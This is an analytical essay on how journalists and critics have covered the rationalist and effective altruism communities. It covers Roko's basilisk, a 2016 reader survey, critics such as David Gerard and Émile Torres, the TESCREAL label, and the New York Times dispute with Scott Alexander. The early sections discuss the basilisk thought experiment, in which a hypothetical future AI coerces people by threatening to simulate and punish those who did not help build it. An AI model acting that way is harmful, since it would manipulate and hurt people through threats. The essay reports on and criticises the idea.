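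Bensinger was defending his own community, but critics support his first point, since RationalWiki's editors also say that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. His second point is right about Roko's conclusion but slightly oversimplified. Roko did mention that a frightened donor might "give even more", and he proposed satisfying the AI cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to AI research, because the ticket would win in some branch of the quantum universe. Readers therefore had some basis for seeing an incentive to donate in the post. However, nobody had produced an example of the institute using the argument to solicit donations.

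### Musk, Grimes and the uses of the story since 2018

The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014. In 2015 the musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in a video. Three years later Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that she had already used it, and wrote to her. When they appeared as a couple in May 2018, news sites had a reason to explain the thought experiment again. Live Science's headline was "This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date".

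Sophie Ward's 2018 article for The Conversation, a site for writing by academics, is typical of press accounts in how far it departs from Roko's version. In her account, people who help to build the AI guarantee their own obsolescence, and people who don't may suffer for eternity. She leaves out the AI's good intentions, Roko's advice not to build it, and the objections to his argument. She quotes Yudkowsky's angriest lines from 2010 and adds the possibility that everyone already lives in a simulation where the AI is handing out rewards and punishments.

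That month the anthropologist Beth Singler published *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), a scholarly article that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form outside any church. The basilisk does resemble Pascal's wager, but LessWrong already had a name, "Pascal's mugging", for the mistake of letting a tiny chance of an enormous consequence dominate a decision, so its members had a reason to distrust the basilisk.

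Some bloggers acknowledged how little they knew about the basilisk. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020), by a critic of rationalism, called it "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong and said it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, by a science blogger at Last Word on Nothing, attributed the danger to "internet folklore" but added that "otherwise-credible people insist that the threat is real".

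Since 2025 writers have also used the basilisk to explain the Zizians. The March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* says that it heavily influenced their philosophy and that LaSota believes the basilisk is real. The article cites a July 2025 New York Times piece by Christopher Beam, which quoted a passage from LaSota's blog. In it, LaSota feared eternal torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" for persisting in trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. LaSota may well have started from Roko's idea, but the quotation alone does not show belief in it.

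Other writers have used the story to criticize people on opposite sides of the AI debate. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) uses it to illustrate the "cult-like devotion" of technology investors who hope that funding AI will make them digital gods. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post, uses it to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence. The blogger quotes a description of the thought experiment from Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, calls the idea a "belief", and attributes it to Yudkowsky's website.

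The blogger is right about the website, but a post there did not represent Yudkowsky's opinion, just as a reader's letter does not represent a newspaper's. The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not depend on any of the basilisk's assumptions. An AI that killed people because they were in its way would not have to simulate or punish anyone, or influence the past.

### Whether rationalists believed it

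A few people were frightened. Roko knew of one, and RationalWiki's editors heard from others. Roko himself is probably the best-documented case. When someone asked whether he was really following his lottery scheme, he answered "sure", and he later put the probability of harm at around one in 500. RationalWiki's editors quote Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, as writing in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

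The best evidence about everyone else is the 2016 survey of readers of LessWrong and related blogs. About 73 per cent of those who answered knew what the basilisk was. The organisers then asked several questions about it, including these three.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): correct, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
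| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you currently worrying about it? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

The people who gave the qualified answer rejected the argument's conclusions, so they can hardly count as believers, and it would be misleading to add the first two columns and report that 28 per cent considered the argument correct. Eight of the 75 also said elsewhere that they did not know what the basilisk was. The organisers regretted leaving out an absurd control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, because a few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything.

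RationalWiki's editors reprinted only the question about anxiety and took the result as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern". The question's wording covers even a moment's unease. When the organisers asked for the longest time anyone had spent worrying, 93 of 1,518 people said a day or more, including 13 who said a month or more. Months of fear are a real harm, but those 13 were under 1 per cent of the people who answered. Respondents with autism were more likely to have felt anxious, and the association was much stronger for anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

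The survey also bears on the suspicion that MIRI profited from the fear. Believers were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but they gave $6,601, roughly 5 per cent of the total, which was in proportion to their numbers. People who worry about AI in general are more likely both to give to MIRI and to worry about the basilisk, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

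These answers are limited because people chose whether to take part, some may have hidden an embarrassing belief, and anyone the idea had driven away by 2016 was probably missing. They also can't show what members thought in July 2010. But they make it very hard to describe the basilisk as a belief that rationalists generally held.

### Why the ban spread the story

Attempts to hide information online often attract attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Here the ban also removed the best evidence against the story, because moderators deleted the refutations along with the argument. Frightened readers could not find the refutations, and journalists could not quote them. Members who wanted to say they didn't believe the argument had to do so elsewhere. In the 2016 survey, 314 people had first read the argument on RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 who had read Roko's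 post.

Critics treat the ban as a sign of cult-like control, and some of the earliest critics were members of the community. In September 2010, a LessWrong member who had been helping the Singularity Institute wrote that its people had gone from "nerdy-but-fun" to "scary-cult-like-weirdos" as soon as he learned of Yudkowsky's reaction. That December, the same member threatened that each time a moderator censored a post, he would email right-wing bloggers to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely.

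In the November 2014 LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a member of the site's Facebook group complained that he and several others had lost access without warning after discussing the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were "a perfectly legitimate target".

Defenders see a moderator who panicked and then handled the result badly. The same thread also supports this reading. Members told Yudkowsky that his approach was wrong-headed, that he came across as angry and hectoring, and that after censoring the subject he could hardly complain when people learned about it from RationalWiki. One proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another admitted to having idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" and was grateful that the affair had shown he was human, but still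 trusted Yudkowsky's judgement far above their own, and was advised to keep working on the hero worship.

Panic explains Yudkowsky's reaction in the first few hours well, but not why the ban continued for years after it had plainly failed. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake. Reporters had good grounds to criticise one man's power over what a community could discuss on its own site, but much weaker grounds for treating his decision as evidence of what its members believed, particularly when so many of them were telling him he was wrong.

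## Critics and former members as reporters' sources

A reporter new to the rationalists faces nearly twenty years of blog posts written in private jargon. Someone who has already read them, or a former member, can save the reporter weeks of work. Journalists covering new religions also relied on such sources, and in Cole's British sample they quoted former members far more often than current ones.

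### The regular critics

Sceptics founded RationalWiki in 2007 in response to a conservative Christian encyclopaedia, and its volunteers later began covering pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and LessWrong. SneerClub began as a Reddit forum for making fun of rationalists. People on both sites know mainly what rationalists have written in public. They remember embarrassing old posts, which a reporter can look up. But they are there to mock, so they have little reason to mention the replies to those posts.

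David Gerard, an Australian systems administrator in London, is active on both RationalWiki and Wikipedia, where he became an administrator in 2004. He has also written two books attacking cryptocurrency. He wrote more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, mostly between 2010 and 2014, and went to meetups, so he knew the forum of those years well. His early RationalWiki page on LessWrong praised Yudkowsky's work as "very thought-provoking" and listed "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky" as the bad side. By 2014 he found much of LessWrong repellent and particularly disliked its occasional discussions of race and IQ. He had campaigned against Scientology in the 1990s, and he regards rationalism and effective altruism as fringe movements too.

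Émile Torres was once part of the effective altruism movement, speaking at its conferences and writing for the Future of Life Institute. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes promoting longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, for about a decade before publicly breaking with it in December 2019. According to the Wikipedia biography *Émile P. Torres*, Torres says the institute ousted them and removed their articles after they turned against it. Some effective altruists dispute parts of Torres's account of those years.

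Torres is a journalist who wants the public to reject longtermism. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) wrote in Salon that marketing and public relations were driving the movement. Reporters who quote Torres are therefore often quoting another writer on the same subject, who also sells a newsletter.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She wants money and attention to go to the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Her experience in the AI industry makes her a strong source on research priorities, but not on life in Berkeley's rationalist group houses.

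Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, works mainly from published documents and funding records, and wants people to be more sceptical of warnings about extinction from AI. In 2016 effective altruism's main funder, Open Philanthropy, and its careers charity, 80,000 Hours, both made AI a priority. Weiss-Blatt argues in the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that the movement had always been devoted to AI risk and had used global poverty to attract donors and recruits, though many outsiders saw the 2016 decisions as a change of direction.

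A former student organiser gives a different account in the newsletter post *The sad decline of effective altruism*, describing a movement that began with a simple duty to help the world's poorest people and later became "entangled with cults". Both accounts could be partly right, since the organiser can say what recruits heard while Weiss-Blatt's documents can show what leaders planned. Some leaders may have worried about AI while most members were giving to malaria charities.

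These critics are not a unified group. Gerard once deleted Torres's Wikipedia page. Torres has called for a moratorium on AI development, a policy position closer to Yudkowsky's than to Weiss-Blatt's. An article that quotes both Torres and Weiss-Blatt as critics of the same "cult" may be combining opposite complaints.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres's acronym, TESCREAL, is now the critics' best-known contribution to the coverage. Torres and Sirius (2023) discuss its seven parts as a "bundle" in *TESCREALism*. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and extropians were a largely libertarian branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians look forward to the singularity, and cosmists hope that people and their machines will spread through the universe. The other three groups are rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists.

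Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements, through shared people and ideas, back to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to perfect humanity. They argue that this inherited vision of utopia helps explain why companies are racing to build AI that can match people at everything. Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* describes a future in which huge numbers of "digital people" live happily in computer simulations. Torres warns that anyone who counts all those lives may be willing to accept terrible harm today to bring them about.

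The best reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. It grants that the concept can help outsiders see where an unfamiliar discussion comes from. But it objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The objection is sound, because the acronym covers both the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants the work stopped.

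TESCREAL is therefore more useful for tracing influences than for identifying what a particular person believes. The term also comes with religious vocabulary, since Torres calls the bundle "a new, secular religion".

### How a claim travels through Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors may not add their own research to articles. They must rely on sources that editors consider reliable, which usually include large newspapers. A critic's blog post seldom qualifies, but a news story that quotes the critic does. The next reporter to cover the subject may well begin by reading the Wikipedia article.

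In 2024 a blogger published a long investigation of Gerard's editing. It traced a similar route for a claim linking LessWrong to neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement inspired by the programmer Curtis Yarvin.

1. TechCrunch, a technology site, mentioned in one sentence that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong and on another forum, Hacker News.
2. In 2014 Gerard added LessWrong to RationalWiki's article on neoreaction. His main evidence was Michael Anissimov, the former MIRI employee, who had become a neoreactionary.
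3. In 2016 his friend Elizabeth Sandifer raised money for *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, a book of essays whose title piece discusses Yudkowsky and Yarvin together. Gerard said he had spent six months researching, editing and publicising it.
4. A friend of Sandifer's wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard cited the essay in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong.
5. Gerard later added citations to Breitbart and to the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which had made the same connection.

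Anyone can check Gerard's edits in the public page histories, and Sandifer thanked him in her book. It is much less certain that Breitbart and the German newspaper took the claim from pages Gerard had worked on, as the blogger suspected. One of Breitbart's two writers did not remember the context, the other had not replied, and the newspaper's editors said the notes no longer existed. The resemblance is suggestive, but both newsrooms could also have taken the claim from TechCrunch.

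The claim was also partly true. Neoreactionaries posted on LessWrong, though they were a small minority in its surveys. One reader who admired the investigation thought it understated the connection, and pointed to Yarvin's party after a recent forecasting conference that many rationalists attended. Gerard had added a survey to the Wikipedia article in which fewer than 2 per cent of members identified as neoreactionaries, but he removed it when he gave neoreaction its own section, so the article no longer showed how few they were.

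Wikipedia's rules made that loss hard to reverse. When another editor tried to list the subjects LessWrong members discussed more often, Gerard asked for reliable sources, but few newspapers had reported on ordinary threads about probability or motivation. In 2018 he deleted news of the site's redesign for lack of such sources. An article written this way covers what the press found interesting, even if every sentence has a good citation.

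### Gerard's defence and the New York Times

The blogger wrote that he was not neutral, because he had friends among the rationalists and disliked what Gerard had done to their reputation. His evidence about the edits is strong because the pages are public, but his explanation that Gerard was behaving like a spurned former partner is a guess.

Gerard declined to be interviewed, saying it would not be a productive use of his time and that the blogger could "cobble together something from the extant public records". On Wikipedia he had answered similar complaints by pointing to the citations. He said critics who accused him of a conflict of interest should produce edits that showed one. He also rejected the idea that he and rationalist editors were equally partisan, because in his view they were promoting fringe ideas and he was not. This defence has some force, since an encyclopaedia can't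 exclude everyone who has an opinion. But he also told other editors that effective altruists kept recommending "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as a valuable form of charity, and no one has found them making that recommendation.

In 2021, someone proposed banning Gerard from writing about Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, and other editors were divided. One argued that a conflict of interest would have to be mutual, and another that sanctions should prevent future harm instead of punishing past edits. An uninvolved administrator replied that the conflict was obvious to anyone. The ban passed. In July 2025, Gerard resigned as an administrator after other editors opened a recall petition against him.

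The dispute over Alexander led to the most serious claim about Gerard's influence, that he shaped the New York Times article on Slate Star Codex in February 2021. The evidence is his own boasts that he had sent the reporter, Cade Metz, "SO MUCH material" and could "see the ghosts" of it in the published text. He also said that he had encouraged Metz to print Alexander's real name.

These posts are good evidence that Gerard sent material, but weaker evidence that Metz relied on it. Critics like to take credit, and Metz could have found the same public posts himself. Gerard also complained that the newspaper had put the story through a "mealymouthed centrist filter" and that the result "isn't the article we wanted". Metz's earlier coverage of Wikipedia's internal disputes for The Register, a technology site, was often unfavourable to Gerard, so the two men were not old allies. The Register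 (2009) reported that in one such dispute Gerard agreed to give up two special powers on Wikipedia, and the site's arbitration committee agreed to destroy its decision against him.

### Torres's case that effective altruism is a cult

Torres published "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult" in December 2025. The following September, when Anthropic was apparently about to go public, Torres (2026) repeated the charge in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and warned that the share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

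Torres begins the restated case with the leaders. William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, to earn as much as he could and give it away. Torres takes this advice to mean that integrity matters less than results. Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Torres alleges that MacAskill and others knowingly spread the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, while he was living in a $35 million penthouse and flying on private jets.

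Torres makes a similar complaint about MacAskill, who said on television that he gave away half his income. According to a whistleblower at a publicity firm, MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book. A related charity, Effective Ventures, had bought a country house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and Torres says most members learned of it only from Torres's tweet. Torres compares the leaders to televangelists, who don't live the way they preach.

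The house and the prison sentence are matters of record, but a publicity budget is not personal income, so it does not contradict what MacAskill said about his giving. The televangelist comparison is about leaders deceiving the public. Even if every allegation is true, a critic also needs evidence of how the movement controls its members to show that it is a cult in the usual sense.

Effective altruists usually respond on that point. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, a member's post written as general advice, argues that the movement has no oath, initiation or fee, that nobody faces harassment, debt or exclusion for leaving, and that its ideas are free to read and open to criticism. Other members add that no leader could enforce obedience, and that readers have heavily upvoted posts attacking Yudkowsky's essays. Torres would dispute the claim about leaving. Truthdig published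 Torres's account of criticising the movement with a caption saying that the "TESCREAL community keeps a close watch on its critics".

Some members accept that outsiders have reasons for suspicion, including the shared houses, private vocabulary, revered texts and expected apocalypse. The resemblance is real, but a list like this can make very different things seem like parts of one pattern. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* lists the Oxfordshire house alongside a castle in the Czech Republic, a 2023 report of sexual harassment and the popularity of polyamory, and concludes that it is "hard to take in all these stories together and not think: cult". Each story may be accurate, and sexual harassment is serious regardless of the others, but they concern different people and organisations, and the essay gives no evidence that one group controlled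 them all.

### How far to trust people who have left

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about how far to trust former members' accounts. Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist, thought neither scholars nor courts should readily rely on people who publicly turn against a religion. He argued that such people need to explain why they joined and stayed, and often do so by describing themselves as victims of manipulation. Supporters of this view cite James Lewis's research from the 1980s, which found that former members who had been through deprogramming, or had other contact with anti-cult campaigners, remembered their groups much more negatively than other former members did.

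Other scholars found this far too dismissive. Benjamin Zablocki, who had studied communes for many years, compared the accounts of people who had left with those who had stayed, and judged the two groups about equally reliable. The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi argued that before disasters such as Jonestown, hostile accounts were closer to the truth than those of sympathetic academics. He also criticised scholars for accepting help from the groups they studied. The Church of Scientology, for example, published Wilson's essay on former members.

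Beit-Hallahmi chose cases that ended in disaster, so those cases can't show how often hostile accounts of other groups were wrong. Lewis's finding is about attitudes, and a bitter person can still remember a date or a payment correctly. Zablocki's result therefore seems the better guide for a reporter. Leaving a group and staying in it are both reasons to check a person's account.

The right check depends on the claim.

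| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Gerard's material shaped the New York Times article | His messages to Metz, compared with Metz's notes and drafts |
| Leaders used poverty to recruit people for work on AI | Strategy documents from before 2016, and what recruits were told at the time |
| MacAskill knew how Bankman-Fried lived while praising his modesty | Dated messages, or witnesses who saw him at the penthouse |
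| The movement punishes people who leave | Job and grant records for many leavers, including those who never criticised it |

Claims about private mistreatment are seldom so well documented. A reporter can look for messages from the time, friends who heard the story before any journalist called, and witnesses who have not compared their memories, and then ask the accused person to respond. Named accounts of harm, such as those by Zoe Curzi, Jessica Taylor and Sonia Joseph, deserve this checking, and calling the writers "apostates" or "survivors" does not replace it.

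### The risk of relying on current members

Current members have their own reasons to be careful about what they tell reporters. They are free to leave, according to the forum post on preventing a cult, but many in the Bay Area share employers, houses and donors, so leaving can put a person's job, home or funding at risk. Someone who depends on a grant may also play down a problem without being told to.

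Insiders can still report well. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* is by a rationalist who disclosed that the interviewees included friends and former partners, and said these ties had given unusual access to small, secretive groups. The article uses "cults" in its headline, so closeness did not make it uniformly favourable. But it also concludes that one of these groups, Black Lotus, would have been fine without its leader. An outsider would have had more reason to question that judgement, because it spares everyone else there from blame.

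A similar argument broke out over Leverage Research, a private institute with ties to both rationalists and effective altruists. When the writer Lydia Laurenson published a very long history of the institute, David Morris objected in *Crying Through the Walls* that her account was too friendly. Morris had an interest of his own, having written a book about Bankman-Fried with "Cult of Techno-Utopia" in its subtitle.

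Reporters seldom quote people who drifted away without a quarrel, though these former members no longer need the community's jobs or approval and have no public break to justify. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial religious groups. About two thirds said the experience had made them wiser, and fewer than one in ten said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

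## The New York Times and Slate Star Codex, 2020–2021

In the first half of 2020, a reader of Slate Star Codex told Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, that the blog would make a good story. Its author was a psychiatrist in California who wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander, and tried to keep his surname secret. Metz's article appeared in February 2021. By then Alexander had deleted the blog, left his job and revealed his surname himself, and many rationalists had decided the newspaper was their enemy.

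### The surname and the deletion

According to the farewell post by Alexander (2020), Metz described the planned article as mostly positive. It would present the blog as a gathering place for people in technology who had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus. Metz then said that he had discovered Alexander's surname and would have to print it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist friendly with the rationalists and one of Metz's sources, wrote that June in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he too understood that the article would be favourable and that policy required printing the surname.

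Alexander objected that patients who could read his daily opinions would find it harder to treat him as their psychiatrist. He had also received death threats, and one angry reader had contacted his clinic posing as a dissatisfied patient. In *Still Alive*, a January 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, he also cited an experience from early in his career, when he had blogged under his real name. An interviewer for a psychiatry job had found the blog and asked whether it showed that he was unprofessional. He failed to get any position that year and nearly had to give up medicine.

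In late June 2020 Alexander took down all 1,557 posts and left only an explanation, which more than half a million people read. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote, a line CoinDesk quoted in defence of pseudonyms. Between 7,500 and 8,000 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed a petition asking the newspaper to respect his wishes. Alexander also asked readers to write to one of the newspaper's technology editors. He later apologised, because he had imagined a large staff sorting the emails, but hundreds or thousands had gone to the editor's personal work inbox.

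The Times would not discuss an unpublished article. Its spokeswoman, Eileen Murphy, said that in reporting on influential people it aimed to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020) paired her statement with a 2017 article by the newspaper's standards editor, Philip Corbett, who wrote that no guidelines could cover every case and that editors tried to balance fairness and privacy against telling readers what they knew. This left the decision to editors' judgement, although by Alexander's account Metz had described a rule. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the policy, and he said each explained it differently.

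The newspaper had strict rules about anonymity. But *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?* (Jackson, 2020) pointed out that these rules mainly concern anonymous people who comment on something other than themselves. Jackson could not see why the newspaper's article needed the surname, though he warned that supporters were relying on Alexander's word for what had happened.

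In a conversation on 16 March 2024, which ZMD published on LessWrong as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz gave his reasons for using Alexander's surname. He argued that Alexander was influential, and that a newspaper should withhold a fact about an influential person only for a very good reason, such as real danger. He said that he and his colleagues had discussed the question countless times. He also said that he had found the surname in less than five minutes, and that a newspaper fails in its purpose if it leaves out something so obvious.

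Metz's five-minute search for the surname started from the blog, so it didn't address Alexander's worry that a patient or employer would search for his surname and find the blog. An article in the New York Times would have made that much easier. But Alexander admitted in January 2021 that he had no particularly strong argument about danger, and that anonymity mostly let him feel "safe and comfortable". The underlying disagreement was over whether a newspaper needed a reason to print a private name, as Alexander thought, or a reason to leave it out, as Metz did. Alexander had the better case, because the surname would have told readers very little in an article about a blog's influence.

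### The New Yorker's account

The New Yorker published Lewis-Kraus (2020), *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, on 9 July 2020, before the Times published its own article. The subtitle called the blogger "a mascot and martyr" in a struggle against the newspaper. The economist Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the article "long, perceptive, reasonably fair". He noted that it mostly criticised the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley, and that it did not print the blogger's surname. The surname was evidently not needed to write critically about the blog and its readers.

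Most of the blog's readers on Reddit liked the article, according to de Marco (2020) in *Scooped*, but a few suspected a plot. One person in the forum thread *RIP Slate Star Codex* thought it was a "plausibly deniable shot" by the Times through another publication. Metz told ZMD that the article had not been fair to his point of view.

By 21 July Alexander had put the old posts back and was "cautiously optimistic" that the Times had changed its mind. In January 2021 he began writing again, at Astral Codex Ten, and signed the first post with his full name, Scott Siskind. He believed the Times had dropped the story and wrote that he had no remaining quarrel with the newspaper.

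### How the Times article argues

"Silicon Valley's Safe Space" appeared on 13 February 2021. Alexander's surname was no longer a secret, so the dispute moved to what the article said about the blog. In his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias summarized the article's argument: influential people in Silicon Valley read Alexander, Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. This is an opponent's summary, but it shows the argument's weak step, because people don't adopt every opinion of a blogger they read. Yglesias also noted that the blog's readers included journalists and columnists with no connection to the technology industry.

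The reporter Eric Newcomer defended the article in *Weekend reading*, arguing that investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have great power and seldom explain their political philosophy, so outsiders look for clues in what they read. That is a good reason to report on the blog, but what investors read is a poor guide to how an industry behaves. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* pointed out that technology companies had supported the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms.

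Metz's most important new reporting concerned an investor, Balaji Srinivasan. After TechCrunch wrote about links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley, Srinivasan exchanged emails with Curtis Yarvin, the neoreactionary writer. In one email seen by the Times, he suggested setting Yarvin's followers on "a single vulnerable hostile reporter", whose personal details they would publish. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) rightly covered only this passage, which is direct evidence that a powerful investor considered intimidating the press.

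But the emails were between Srinivasan and Yarvin. Alexander said he had only slight links to the right-wing figures in the article. By his account, he had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party, and had written a 30,000-word condemnation of another of them. He did joke in January 2021 that Srinivasan had sent him ideas for dealing with journalists that the Geneva Convention would forbid. Newcomer took the joke as a sign that Alexander liked to stay close to such people while appearing to keep his distance.

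### The passage on Charles Murray

Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and I.Q." Murray, a political scientist, proposed the link in his book *The Bell Curve*. In the next sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. The notes to the podcast episode *Slate Star Codex Versus The New York Times* link to both posts, from May 2016 and June 2017.

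The 2016 post was about poverty. Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old lorry driver in Kentucky could learn to program computers, and thought Murray doubted it too. "His solution is a basic income guarantee, and I guess that's mine too," he wrote. Another blog, Assistant Village Idiot (2016), quoted the paragraph the next day, so Alexander can't have rewritten it after the quarrel began. He was a little more hopeful about reducing extreme poverty in a follow-up that June, Slate Star Codex's *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016), but still favoured giving people money.

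Each of Metz's two sentences is accurate, but together they suggest that Alexander shares Murray's beliefs about race. That suggestion comes mainly from the clause after Murray's name. Metz could have written that Alexander aligned himself with Charles Murray, who wants the state to guarantee everyone an income. That would have been equally accurate and would have described what the two men agreed about.

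Alexander's reply, *Statement on New York Times Article*, also simplified the post by calling the point of agreement "unrelated" to Murray's beliefs about race and intelligence. The paragraph does not mention race, but in it Alexander wrote that neither he nor Murray would reduce *all* class differences to heredity, and that Murray was probably not hopeful about the driver's children either. In Slate Star Codex's *Links 5/17*, he said that "the hereditarian left" was about as close as he would get to a useful label for himself. An accurate sentence would have said that he agreed with Murray about class, heredity and a basic income.

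Soon after the Times article appeared, Topher Brennan, an acquaintance of Alexander's, published screenshots of an email that he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014. Brennan told Newcomer that the screenshots were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment when Newcomer asked whether he disputed them.

The text, as reproduced in segyges's *The Scott Alexander Email*, lists reasons for reading neoreactionaries. The first is that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". HBD stands for "human biodiversity", a label for claims about genetic differences between human populations. One supporting link leads to a long post arguing that the gap in measured intelligence between Black and white Americans is probably highly heritable. The writer asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said this.

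Newcomer considered the email proof that Alexander had quietly embraced reactionaries while keeping his distance in public. A defender in the LessWrong thread *Human biodiversity part 4* read it as the work of someone who had found a few valuable ideas in a great deal of garbage. The defender's reading fits the email's stated purpose of showing that neoreactionaries were worth Alexander's time, but Alexander still made the claim about HBD, which comes first on the email's list.

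If the email is genuine, Alexander privately thought in 2014 that a genetic explanation of racial differences might be partly right, so Metz's suspicion had some basis. The passage was still unfair, because it relied on a post about poverty and the email was not yet public when the article appeared. The email also makes Alexander's statement less credible. In it, he called the implication that he agreed with Murray on race a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood" but did not say what he believed.

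Metz also had better material publicly available. Yglesias quoted a post in which Alexander calculated that the bus fares people spent getting to Black Lives Matter protests could have saved ten times as many Black lives as the protests if donated to a malaria charity. Many Times readers would have found that offensive, and Alexander could not have said it was taken out of context.

### What the article left out

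Alexander answered three other charges. Metz had written that Alexander described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had meant one group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. He added that he had crossed out the sentence years earlier and asked people to stop quoting it. He also denied being hostile to women in technology and dismissed his supposed ties to the right as a few degrees of social separation.

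Alexander also believed that the newspaper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. In January he had offered a less sinister explanation, that Metz first interviewed sympathetic people and sought out Alexander's enemies only after Alexander deleted the blog, perhaps because Metz wondered what he had to hide. Metz told ZMD that the deletion had made it "super clear" how influential Alexander was. This explains the change of tone without assuming a plan to punish anyone. Yglesias, who thought the article was terrible, also found Alexander's retaliation theory too conspiratorial.

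The most detailed criticism came from Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*. He had spent many hours helping Metz and persuading others to talk to him. He found no false statements in the article, but listed fourteen objections to its wording and omissions. Some are matters of taste, such as his dislike of "astoundingly verbose" as a description of Alexander's prose. Several others concern facts that could have changed a reader's opinion:

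- Many rationalists had warned about covid-19 in early 2020 and were later right about masks and airborne transmission. Metz had told Aaronson that the early warnings were part of why he wanted to write about them.
- Alexander had persuaded some of his readers not to vote for Trump, which counts against describing the blog only as a route to the far right.
- Metz called Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher" without mentioning that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit him with a central role in AI safety.

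The omission about covid-19 is the most serious. A reporter may drop the idea that first drew him to a story, but this article was about whether the rationalists' way of thinking was dangerous, and the pandemic was the best-known case where that thinking had served them well.

Metz did not accept that the article was unfair. "If you have read it, read it again," he told Newcomer. When ZMD challenged him about Murray in 2024, he answered that what he wrote was true, that people could interpret it in different ways, and that Alexander and his readers often kept "dancing around those areas". He added that much of the reporting behind the story had not made it into print, but readers can judge only what was published.

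ZMD also asked about Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and rationalist. Metz had written that she thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she wanted him to "prove statistically" who was right. Piper told ZMD that they had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested checking its annual reader survey or the traffic to right-wing sites. Metz said he had checked everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. Her suggestion was sensible whatever she had approved, because the example of a few notorious readers doesn't show how the blog affected the others.

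### A closed circle, and a lasting distrust

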